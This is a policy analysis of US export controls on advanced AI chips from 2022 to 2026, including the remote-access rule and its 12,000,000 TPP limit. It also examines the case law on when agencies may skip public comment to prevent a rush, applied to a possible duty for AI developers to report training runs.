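Commenters on the 2022 rule pointed out several mistakes to BIS. It had put a second, stricter control on technology for some advanced computers, so companies needed permission to send it to any country except Canada. BIS agreed that it had not intended this and removed the control in the 2023 rule, about a year after imposing it. Commenters also complained that BIS had not defined "operation", although the processing limit depended on counting operations. BIS introduced TPP partly to fix this.

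The 2023 rule also had errors. BIS wrote, in reply to a question about the transfer rate, that it was keeping that test, but the new limits do not contain it. More seriously, BIS listed computers containing chips that needed a licence, but did not clearly list computers containing chips that needed only notification. A seller could have argued that it had to report such a chip on its own but not inside a server.

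BIS corrected this in a further rule published on 4 April 2024, 162 days after the original. In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, BIS explained that the notification requirement for certain chips also applied to computers and other products containing them. It also clarified that companies needed a licence to export parts that would eventually go into Chinese chipmaking equipment, even if the parts went somewhere else first. BIS acknowledged that it was answering questions from industry. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) quotes a summary that describes the rule's purpose as correcting "inadvertent errors".

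If BIS had taken comments for a month before the 2023 rule took effect, commenters would probably have noticed the gap in the reporting duty, because sellers would have had to work out which products to report. They might not have pointed out the loophole that allowed the A800. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. One commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, but BIS's summary includes no warning that a seller could lower it to avoid the rule, although Nvidia was already doing so. Companies have good reason to report a rule's mistakes if they lose money from them, but not if they profit. A regulator looking for loopholes would do better to ask independent engineers to design a product that escapes the rule.

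The Bureau of Industry and Security also left itself little time to use the comments on the 2023 rule. They were due by 18 December, a month after the rule took effect. The bureau extended the deadline to 18 January 2024 and received 41 comments, according to its docket.

### Would a model developer behave like a chip seller?

Nvidia's conduct is a good guide to how closely a company will design to a published limit. A developer could do the same at lower cost, because it only has to change a training plan. It would lose almost no capability by stopping just short of a threshold, whereas Nvidia gave up most of the H100's speed to make the H20. It could also move some of the work into a category that does not count toward the threshold, which would be its equivalent of the A800.

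The chip case is a worse guide to how hard a developer would rush before a deadline. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales to lose, whereas BIS expected its 2024 reports to take a few hundred hours a year, which is little reason to rearrange a training run. Developers would have more reason to rush if a new threshold brought expensive safety tests, a delay before release or a risk of large fines.

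Export rules also can't reach chips that have already arrived abroad, so a shipment made the day before a rule takes effect permanently benefits both the seller and its customers. A developer usually keeps its model on its own servers, where a later duty can still apply to it. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in a position much closer to the chip seller's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is easier to control than models because it is tangible and comes from very few suppliers, while people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models. Published weights would therefore spread further than a stockpile of chips.

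Regulators would probably also take longer to notice a developer's redesign. Nvidia had to tell customers what the A800 could do to sell it, so officials knew about the slower links within weeks, but they still took a year to respond. A developer does not have to tell anyone how it divided its computation between pre-training and generating synthetic data. A light reporting duty below the main threshold, like the one BIS created for weaker chips, would help officials see such changes. It would have to start well below that threshold, because Nvidia designed the H20 to fall under BIS's reporting limit as well.

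## Three US export rules issued without prior comment, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three more major export rules without first taking public comments, as its exemption allows. It never enforced the first, the AI Diffusion Framework, and suspended the second, the Affiliates Rule, after about six weeks. The third, the remote-access rule, restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. It took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection.

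| | AI Diffusion Framework | Affiliates Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Unofficial warning | Public criticism of a draft about a week before | Press reports from May 2025 | A pending bill, a year of public calls and press reports of a draft |
| Lead time after publication | 120 days for most duties, a year for a few | None | None, but 90 days for existing providers |
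| Comments | After publication | After publication | Until 19 January 2027 |
| Outcome | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | Suspended until at least 10 January 2027 | In force |

### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS announced the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). The framework would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with stricter terms for some countries than for others. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would also have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

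BIS more likely skipped prior comment because of timing than because it feared repositioning. A proposal published in January 2025 would have been left for the next administration to finish or drop. Although the rule took effect on publication, companies had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it, so buyers could still order chips under the old terms. The contents weren't secret either, since Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, had attacked the draft in a public blog post about a week before the announcement.

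The long lead time had the same effect. Most of the duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, and that month BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this decision as coming amid protests from industry and US allies. BIS might have written a milder rule if it had heard those protests first, but Trump's officials could have abandoned that one too.

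BIS never enforced the rule but left it in place for another 18 months. Parts of it restated older guidance, and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule 673 days after publishing it, which removed the 10^26 control on model weights.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. A listed company could often avoid this restriction by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Affiliates Rule extended the restriction to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and it took effect immediately.

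With a month's notice, a listed company could have had its subsidiary stockpile American parts, or cut its stake in the subsidiary to 49% by selling shares. Issuing the rule without notice prevented the stockpiling, but a company could still sell the shares afterward.

The US suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and the White House announced the deal two days later. In return, China would suspend its new restrictions on rare-earth exports. The rule's suspension began on 10 November. The lack of consultation does not appear to have played any part in this, since Trump could have agreed to suspend the rule just as easily if BIS had taken comments first.

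The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 5 November BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end date to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. Exporters learned four days before the deadline that they would not yet have to check who owned their customers. BIS also stated that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule, published more than 13 months earlier, and would do so in a later rulemaking.

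### Renting the chips instead of buying them

Since October 2023, a company has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world for an entity headquartered in China. A Chinese developer could still rent time on such chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example. BIS had advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

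*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Much of the new capacity served Chinese customers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, but even half that amount would be a large gap in the controls.

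In its press release, BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to close that gap and stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites the security risk that China and other adversaries could use rented computing power to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and accused China of having exploited such loopholes for years.

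### A limit of 758 chips

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the limit is

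12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and the 758th chip takes the data centre over it. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, it takes only 334.

The thresholds for AI models are set in operations, so comparing them with this limit requires a conversion. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. A cluster of that size running at 40% of full speed would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 together have about 2.7 times the permitted TPP.

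To prevent obvious ways around the limit, BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, but these would be useful only for running finished models, not for one large training run.

The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt.

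In the same rule, BIS required a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also reduced the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that a Chinese-designed chip needs no licence.

### Three days, 30 days and 90 days

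Companies had very little time with the final text, but BIS did not apply all of it at once:

- 16 November 2026: BIS filed the rule for public inspection, although its press release bears the previous day's date.
- 19 November: the rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect.
- 19 December: the 30 days of relief for shipments already under way ended.
- 19 January 2027: public comments close, 60 days after publication with an extra day for a public holiday.
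- 17 February 2027: data centres that already provided significant computing power to covered companies need a licence to continue.

The relief for shipments slightly weakened the surprise. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that chips already in transit on the publication date could travel under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. A supplier that read the text on 16 November had three days to get chips onto an aircraft. BIS could have prevented this by limiting the relief to shipments that had left before it filed the rule. Nobody appears to have published evidence of a rush in those three days, and any rush would have had to be small.

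The 90 days for existing providers make more sense. A data centre needs time to replace its main customer, and cutting that customer off overnight could harm others who share the same equipment. Providers also gained little by signing up Chinese customers just before the rule, because they would need licences for them by February. BIS gave providers time to apply for licences without permanently exempting what they had already built.

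However, BIS was vague about the penalty for missing the deadline, saying that providers without a licence would "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a data centre that plans to buy more chips, but less so to one that already has enough for several years.

### What the law firms objected to

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power for every part of the rule. Requiring a licence to ship chips to a data centre that will serve a Chinese company is fairly conventional, since BIS has long restricted exports by intended use. It is harder to justify requiring one when a Malaysian data centre that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer, because the chips do not move or change owner. BIS calls the new use a "transfer (in-country)", a term that normally describes a change of user or purpose within a foreign country.

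BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act strengthens this objection. The bill would expressly give BIS authority over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute. Congress has not passed the bill. Consultation could not have given BIS this authority, but it would have let data centres question whether BIS had it before they had to reorganise their business.

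The undefined terms are a more ordinary drafting problem. BIS did not define "remote access" or, specifically, the "significant" computing power for which existing providers need a licence, although it probably meant the 12,000,000 limit. WilmerHale could not tell which prohibition those licences would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) found it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A data centre operator that had signed a contract with a Chinese customer but not yet switched on the chips might argue that it qualified, and BIS might disagree. A month of public comment would probably have exposed these gaps, because providers would have had to work out which of their contracts the rule covered.

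WilmerHale also calls the limit of 12,000,000 TPP notably low. The AI Diffusion Framework would have let an exporter send each customer more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence. But the older figure counted chips sold in a year, while the new one counts the computing power that covered companies can use. Whether the new limit is too low also depends on what BIS wants to prevent. BIS could have set a much higher limit if it cared only about training the largest models, but it also wants to restrict running advanced models, and ChinaTalk notes that the limit is low enough to cover large deployments of finished models.

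BIS's most contentious claim in the document is that some of this business had been illegal since 2023, because the older rule covers chips exported "for" a Chinese entity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that end up with the Chinese company itself. In BIS's view, it also covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf and chips for a data centre where such a company would remotely use more than half the capacity. BIS told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves.

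This reading is legally arguable because BIS's 2009 advice concerned the company that rents out computing power, while the 2023 rule concerns the company that exports the chips, so the two need not conflict. But if BIS had thought its new rule already covered the largest rental arrangements, it would have had less reason to ask the public about rented chips in 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the claims contestable, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

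This claim also undermines the 90 days of relief. If a Chinese company uses 60% of a Malaysian data centre, the operator has to describe that arrangement to BIS when applying for a licence, and BIS may then treat the description as evidence that someone exported the chips illegally. A cautious operator might drop the customer instead of applying, or keep the customer and not tell BIS. Unlike a look-back date set at the announcement, BIS's interpretation reaches back about three years, to a time when its published advice suggested the opposite.

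### Was anyone surprised?

Companies had long known that a rule like this might come. BIS had described the gap publicly in October 2023. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Commerce had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, two of the five countries in the final version. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The same week, BIS published a rule that allowed certain chip sales to China only if the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

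Policy experts had called for the rule for a year, according to ChinaTalk. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it "long-awaited". But Morrison Foerster found that companies had generally expected only some of the changes, and that the others would have major effects on many industries.

A bill or a leaked draft is a poor substitute for a formal proposal. Companies could guess the subject of the rule from one, but they could not plan around details that officials might still change. Large companies with lobbyists and lawyers in Washington could also follow the drafts more easily than a data centre operator in Johor, the Malaysian state where much of the rented capacity is. BIS faced many of the disadvantages of giving notice but got few of the benefits, since it received no organised criticism of the text.

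Disagreement within the government may explain why the rule took so long. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were divided over whether to issue it. Once they had agreed, three days' notice avoided a last-minute rush, but by then 37 months had passed since BIS first asked the public about the gap. BIS would have closed the gap several months earlier if it had proposed the rule in January 2026, taken comments for 60 days and issued the final version in the summer.

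A formal proposal could still have caused a rush even though the bill did not, because a company might ignore a bill stuck in Congress but act on a draft rule from the agency that issues its licences. BIS could have dealt with this by announcing that the licence requirement would also apply to any capacity rented to covered companies after the date of the proposal.

### What companies did before and after the rule

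Data centres that probably serve Chinese tenants grew quickly around Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam in 2026. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, they added capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100s between January and October. Some companies may have hurried to get chips in place before the rule. But Chinese demand was growing anyway, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had expected large Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029. Without the builders' original schedules, nobody can tell how much of the growth, if any, the coming rule caused.

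At least one deal was cancelled, though. In early November Oracle dropped a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Even if the chips were all H100s, the lease would have been more than 130 times the limit. The private warning worked before the rule existed, probably because Oracle depends on the US government's goodwill in ways that a foreign operator does not.

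After the rule came out, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. They were responding to the new requirements for chip factories. ChinaTalk expects BIS eventually to approve most of the phone chips, so the pause has probably stopped some harmless trade. Companies that must comply at once tend to stop more than a rule requires, as Anthropic did with its shutdown in June.

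The rule leaves at least two possible workarounds. Chinese developers can still rent chips in US data centres without anyone needing an export licence under the rule, because the chips have not left the country. ChinaTalk expects officials to address this. BIS also exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs such systems, and officials would struggle to check remotely whether a rented chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

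The effects will depend on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented capacity that the US actually cuts off would delay the growth of China's most advanced computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. It will judge them case by case and has not stated what factors it will weigh. If it approves most of them, the rule will mainly be a reporting duty.

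### How long rules made without comment last

The first two rules failed for political reasons. A new administration did not want the AI Diffusion Framework, and allies had protested against it. Trump had something to gain by suspending the Affiliates Rule. BIS also issued the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 without consultation, and their main restrictions survived a change of president. Three or four rules are too few to show whether prior comment would have made a difference.

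The exemption makes an export rule easier to drop. An agency without it would normally have to propose a long suspension and take comments, which gives the rule's supporters time to object and perhaps to sue. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule twice without asking for comments. The remote-access rule could be dropped the same way, because China would presumably like it withdrawn and Trump has already traded one export rule for concessions.

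BIS can still repair the remote-access rule before its hardest deadline, when existing providers need their licences. Comments close 29 days before that, which is enough time to define "significant" and say which contracts qualify for the relief, but BIS would have to read the comments much faster than it read those on the Affiliates Rule.

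## When US courts let agencies skip notice to prevent a rush

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could issue its chip rules without prior comment because Congress had exempted export controls from the usual procedure. An agency that made developers report training runs inside the United States would normally have to justify to a court why it skipped comment. It could argue that a public proposal would set off the rush the agency wants to prevent. Judges accepted this argument for price controls in the 1970s and 1980s. They later rejected it for pipeline construction and border crossings because the agencies had offered too little evidence.

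### The exceptions and their tests

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code contains three relevant exceptions to the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements of notice, comment and 30 days' lead time.

| Exception | What the agency may skip | Test | Would it cover a duty to report domestic training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cause, section 553(b)(B) | The proposal and prior comments | Notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Only with evidence of urgency or harm |
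| Good cause, section 553(d)(3) | The 30 days of lead time | Some courts weigh the need for immediate effect against companies' need for time to prepare | Possibly, if companies could comply quickly |
| Foreign affairs, section 553(a)(1) | Both | The rule involves a foreign affairs function of the United States | Probably not |

An agency that claims good cause must publish its finding and brief reasons with the rule. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains how courts have applied the three grounds for skipping comment. Comment is "unnecessary" only if the agency has no discretion or the rule is too minor to interest the public, so a new compute threshold would hardly qualify. The other two grounds overlap, and courts rarely separate them. Fear of a rush fits "contrary to the public interest" better.

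Some courts apply a looser test when an agency skips the 30 days of lead time than when it skips comment, and the remedy for wrongly skipping lead time is also milder. Two courts suspended the rule for 30 days and then let it take effect, whereas courts usually strike down the whole rule when an agency wrongly skips comment. A rule that relieves a restriction needs no lead time, so an agency could raise a compute threshold with immediate effect once it had taken comments.

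The foreign affairs exemption is broader, because it removes a rule from section 553 altogether. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has asked since *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980) whether public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". Seeking comments on a duty that American developers owe to an American agency seems unlikely to do that, even if the agency were worried about foreign competitors. The exemption would more plausibly cover a rule that carried out an international agreement on incident reporting.

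The good cause exception would govern most domestic reporting rules. If an agency relied on the Defense Production Act, that Act's own waiver would apply instead.

### Why courts accepted surprise for price controls

On 15 August 1971, President Nixon froze most prices, rents and wages for 90 days without notice. The Atlanta Falcons, a football team, had already sold more than 41,000 season tickets at increased prices. The government sued to make the team refund the increase for the five home games it played during the freeze, a total of $407,912. The team argued, among other things, that the government should have proposed the freeze first and taken comments.

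In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths, Inc.* (1974), Judge Hastings rejected a challenge to the lack of notice before a price freeze. He was writing for the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, which heard disputes about economic controls. He wrote that advance notice would have caused "a massive rush to raise prices" before the deadline, and he thought this so obvious that the government did not have to prove it. He also excused the government's failure to publish a finding of good cause for skipping notice with the order. The agency running the freeze added such a finding to its own regulation only on 12 November, the day before the freeze ended.

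The nearest thing to evidence in the opinion was a remark by George Shultz, the President's budget director, that a large rise in wholesale prices in July probably reflected talk of a freeze. Shultz admitted that he had no strong evidence for this. If he was right, rumours had already started the rush, and a formal proposal would have made it worse.

Hastings assumed for the sake of argument that the President is an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Supreme Court later held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not. A president who sets a compute threshold by executive order, as Biden did in 2023, therefore doesn't need good cause to skip public comment, though a department that later puts the threshold into a regulation does need it.

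Advance notice can also lead companies to wait. In December 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, the Cost of Living Council raised the maximum price of some domestic crude oil by a dollar a barrel, effective immediately. In *Nader v. Sawhill*, Judge Tamm (1975) quotes the council's former director, who said that thirty days' notice would have hurt sales and deliveries when supplies were already short. Producers could have held back oil until they were allowed to charge more. The court upheld the increase, although the council had published a different reason for skipping notice, which was to provide "immediate guidance". An AI developer that held back a model until a threshold rose would cause much less harm than a fuel shortage.

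In *Mobil Oil Corporation v. The Department of Energy* (1983), oil companies including Mobil, Exxon, Gulf and Marathon challenged a rule that the government had issued without notice. The rule equalised the prices that refiners charged different classes of customers, and the government feared that refiners would sign long-term contracts to avoid it if warned. The Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals accepted that this was a prediction that could not be proved. It asked only whether the agency had explained its reasons and whether a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion.

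Even the price-control court warned about this argument in *Nader*, saying that too loose a reading of good cause would create an exception that "would swallow the rule".

### The pipeline companies that might have hurried

The closest precedent for an AI reporting duty is Judge Buckley's 1992 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. The commission (FERC) had long let pipeline companies replace old pipes and build certain new facilities without asking permission for each project. On 2 August 1990 it proposed stricter rules and, without first taking public comment, issued an interim rule that required companies to notify it 30 days before such work. Each notice had to include a map, a description of the facilities, and the company's plans for controlling erosion and crossing streams and wetlands.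 FERC estimated that a notice would take about four hours to prepare.

FERC feared that companies would start work early to avoid the stricter rules, and damage the environment in their haste. Under the interim rule, it would at least know about the projects. Buckley accepted that the rule was temporary and required little, but held that this did not excuse FERC from taking comments, because otherwise an agency could skip them for any minor rule, even if it wasn't urgent.

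He then looked for evidence of the rush and found very little:

- One of the existing rules was about 40 years old and the other about 13, yet FERC cited only one company that had harmed the environment while working under either of them. That company had paid a $37 million penalty for damaging archaeological sites.
- The damage came from new construction, so it did not support a duty to report replacement work.
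- At the hearing, FERC's lawyer said the agency had ample practical experience of avoidable damage. Buckley replied that this might be true, but FERC should have given the examples when it claimed good cause.

FERC's one example also did not show that companies hurry when they expect a rule. It showed only that pipeline construction can do damage.

The court struck down FERC's rule. Buckley distinguished *Mobil Oil* because sellers can change prices quickly, whereas companies plan construction well in advance and need time to carry it out. He also thought FERC's later difficulties showed why agencies should consult. Six weeks after issuing the rule, FERC had to clarify two points that Tennessee Gas had raised. The company had said that it often could not tell which pipes needed replacing until it had tested them in the ground, and had asked how the notice period fitted with safety rules that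 required companies to replace dangerous pipes immediately.

A regulator that makes developers report planned training runs would be in much the same position as FERC. It too would be asking about large projects that companies plan in advance, and it would fear that they might hurry to start before the duty applied. Like FERC, it might have trouble proving that they would rush, because BIS expected its 2024 reports to take a few hundred hours a year, which would give developers little reason to reschedule a run. FERC answered that companies feared the unknown burdens of the final rule, and an AI regulator could say the same if it was known to be considering compulsory safety tests.

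The regulator could point to Nvidia's reported rush to deliver chips to China in 2023, but a judge might treat this as Buckley treated the archaeological sites, as evidence about a related activity. Evidence that an AI developer had brought forward a training run or a release to avoid a rule would be far more persuasive.

### Is a training run more like a price or a pipeline?

Buckley's distinction depends on whether companies can act in the time notice gives them. If an agency takes comments for 60 days and then allows 30 days before the rule binds, developers have at least 90 days, plus the time the agency takes to answer the comments. The developer with 100,000 A100 chips in the earlier Illinois example could finish its run in about half of those 90 days. A developer that still had to find the chips and prepare the data probably could not. A new run therefore resembles a price change for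 some companies and a pipeline for others.

Developers can very quickly release a finished model, publish its weights or move work between training stages that a rule counts differently. A regulator would have its strongest case for skipping notice when a rule change affects one of these steps.

A developer that sued would probably argue that the agency could have removed developers' reason to rush by also covering finished models, as the interim duty of 2023 did, and then taken comments as usual. This argument does not work for published weights, because a later duty cannot undo their release.

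### The feared surge at the border

In two cases the Department of Homeland Security argued that proposing changes to asylum procedures would lead more people to cross the border during the comment period. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument for lack of evidence in *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018) and again in *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Biden* (2021). A trial court in Washington rejected it for the same reason in 2020.

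The Ninth Circuit reasoned that notice of a rule will often, and perhaps always, cause some temporary increase in the conduct the rule covers. If that increase were enough to justify skipping public comment, agencies could usually skip it. An AI regulator would therefore need evidence that the rush would be unusually large or harmful, and showing that a few developers might start their training runs earlier would not be enough.

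In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency needs more than an unsupported assertion of danger to skip public comment. The Federal Communications Commission had skipped it because a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls was spending money at an unsustainable rate. The court called this a cause for concern but "hardly a crisis". An AI regulator that skipped comment by citing an "unacceptable risk" from unreported training runs, without saying which runs or what could go wrong, would probably lose for the same reason.

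A court is more likely to accept a prediction of a rush if the agency has documented it well. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute such as the Administrative Procedure Act means, but they still defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact. A court would therefore decide independently whether the facts amounted to good cause to skip notice, but it would not require the regulator to prove exactly how many developers would hurry.

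Courts are more willing to let agencies skip notice when the danger already exists. The Ninth Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration issue safety rules for helicopter tours in Hawaii without first taking public comment, after seven fatal accidents in nine months. By analogy, an AI agency could probably skip notice to require immediate reports about a kind of failure that had already caused several serious incidents.

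An agency that claims good cause to skip notice would have to move quickly. The Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for an emergency COVID-19 rule, but other courts have held that delays of six to eight months undermined claims of urgency. A regulator that wants to close a loophole may need a year to understand the practice and draft a good rule. The danger that developers will rush to use the loophole is just as great at the end of that year, because the announcement triggers the rush. But courts generally treat good cause as an emergency procedure, so a developer challenging the rule would cite the delay as evidence that it was not urgent.

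### Taking comments afterwards

Agencies skip comment far more often than one would expect from the case law. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined rules from 2003 to 2010. Agencies had published no proposal for about 35% of major rules, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and about 44% of the rest. Among the rules without a proposal, they cited good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others. By these figures, agencies claimed good cause for roughly 27% of all rules in each group. Many of the good-cause rules were technical corrections or had statutory deadlines, and presumably nobody had much reason to challenge them.

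Agencies often invite comments after issuing a rule, but they do not always respond to them. GAO examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but in 26 of those cases, about a third, they neither responded nor issued a follow-up rule. One agency received 4,627 comments on its definition of a pre-existing medical condition and had published no reply. Agencies that did respond often improved the rule. GAO asked the White House budget office to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond, but the office has not done so, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

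The Supreme Court has since given agencies a strong reason to answer comments they receive after issuing a rule. *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) concerned interim final rules that exempted some employers from covering contraception. The agencies had taken comments after issuing the interim rules and then published final ones. Some lower courts had asked whether an agency in this position had kept a "real open-mindedness" towards its critics, but the Supreme Court found no basis for that test in the Administrative Procedure Act. It held that requesting comments on the interim rules had served the same purpose as requesting comments on a proposal, so any procedural error was harmless.

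An AI regulator could therefore issue an interim rule without notice, take comments, and replace it with a final rule that would be hard to challenge for lack of consultation. Courts may also dismiss a challenge to the interim rule once the final one has replaced it. The regulator is most vulnerable to a challenge in the months between the two rules, when a developer can still ask a court to strike down the interim rule. The pipeline case suggests that a ruling may take a while. FERC's rule had been in force for well over a year when the court vacated it, and had already covered the period in which FERC expected the rush. A developer that could show urgent harm might get a court to suspend a rule much sooner.

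The weakness of this procedure is that officials may be reluctant to change a rule they are already enforcing. One appeals court wrote in 1975 that comments made "after all the crucial decisions have been made" cannot replace criticism while the rule is being written. This objection carries less legal weight after *Little Sisters*, but it is still a sensible practical concern.

In *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, encourages agencies to issue an interim final rule when notice and comment would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. They should take comments afterward for at least 30 days, and in most cases at least 60. The Conference also recommends letting the public comment on the claim of good cause as well as on the rule. The agency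 should then publish a new final rule as quickly as it can, answer all significant comments, and keep, change or withdraw the interim version.

ACUS also wants agencies to consult in other ways before they claim good cause, such as by requesting information or meeting with the people affected. It accepts that such consultation can do the same harm as a formal proposal, but considers this rare. An AI regulator might ask all developers how they count the computation used to generate synthetic data. The answers would give the regulator evidence without revealing a particular rule, although a developer that relied on a gap in the counting rules would guess why the regulator was asking.

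### Wider use of the exception since 2025

President Trump told agency heads on 9 April 2025 to use the good cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. Agencies have also cited good cause when extending compliance deadlines and when repealing rules on his instructions, including a definition of "showerhead". These agencies wanted to remove burdens quickly and had little concern about a rush.

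The instruction conflicts with an older decision. In *Consumer Energy Council of America v. FERC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency cannot skip comment just by declaring its own rule defective, because the public may want to comment on whether the rule is defective. In *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020), the same court allowed the Department of the Interior to withdraw rules without comment, but only after a court had found that the department issued them improperly. If there were a federal reporting rule for training runs, a new administration that disliked it might try to repeal it immediately, without comment, on the ground that it was unlawful. Under these precedents, the rule's supporters would have a good chance of stopping the repeal unless a court had already struck the rule down.

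### What an AI regulator should put on record

The regulator should publish its evidence with the rule, since a court may refuse to consider reasons that its lawyers offer later. This would not spoil the surprise, because developers would read the evidence only when the rule was already in force. To rely on fear of a rush, it would need findings on these points:

- **Who could hurry.** The regulator should state how many developers could start or finish a relevant run, or release a model, before an ordinary rule took effect. "Three companies have clusters large enough to finish such a run within 60 days" would be much better than "developers may accelerate training".
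- **Why they would.** It should compare what the new duty would cost a developer with the cost of changing its plans. The best evidence would be a developer that had already changed a run or release to avoid a rule.
- **What harm would follow.** Missing a report is a weak reason by itself. The release of weights that nobody can recall, or of a model whose developer had cut its tests short, would be a stronger one.
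- **Why a different rule would not help.** The regulator should explain why it could not remove the advantage of hurrying by covering existing models too.
- **When it learned of the problem.** A dated account of its investigation would help it answer the charge that it had waited too long to claim urgency.

The regulator would need such findings for each part of the rule. Evidence that developers might rush to publish weights would not justify skipping comment on a new form for reporting incidents, just as damage from new pipelines did not justify FERC's rule on replacements. The regulator should separately explain why the rule must take effect in less than 30 days, taking into account how long developers need to prepare.

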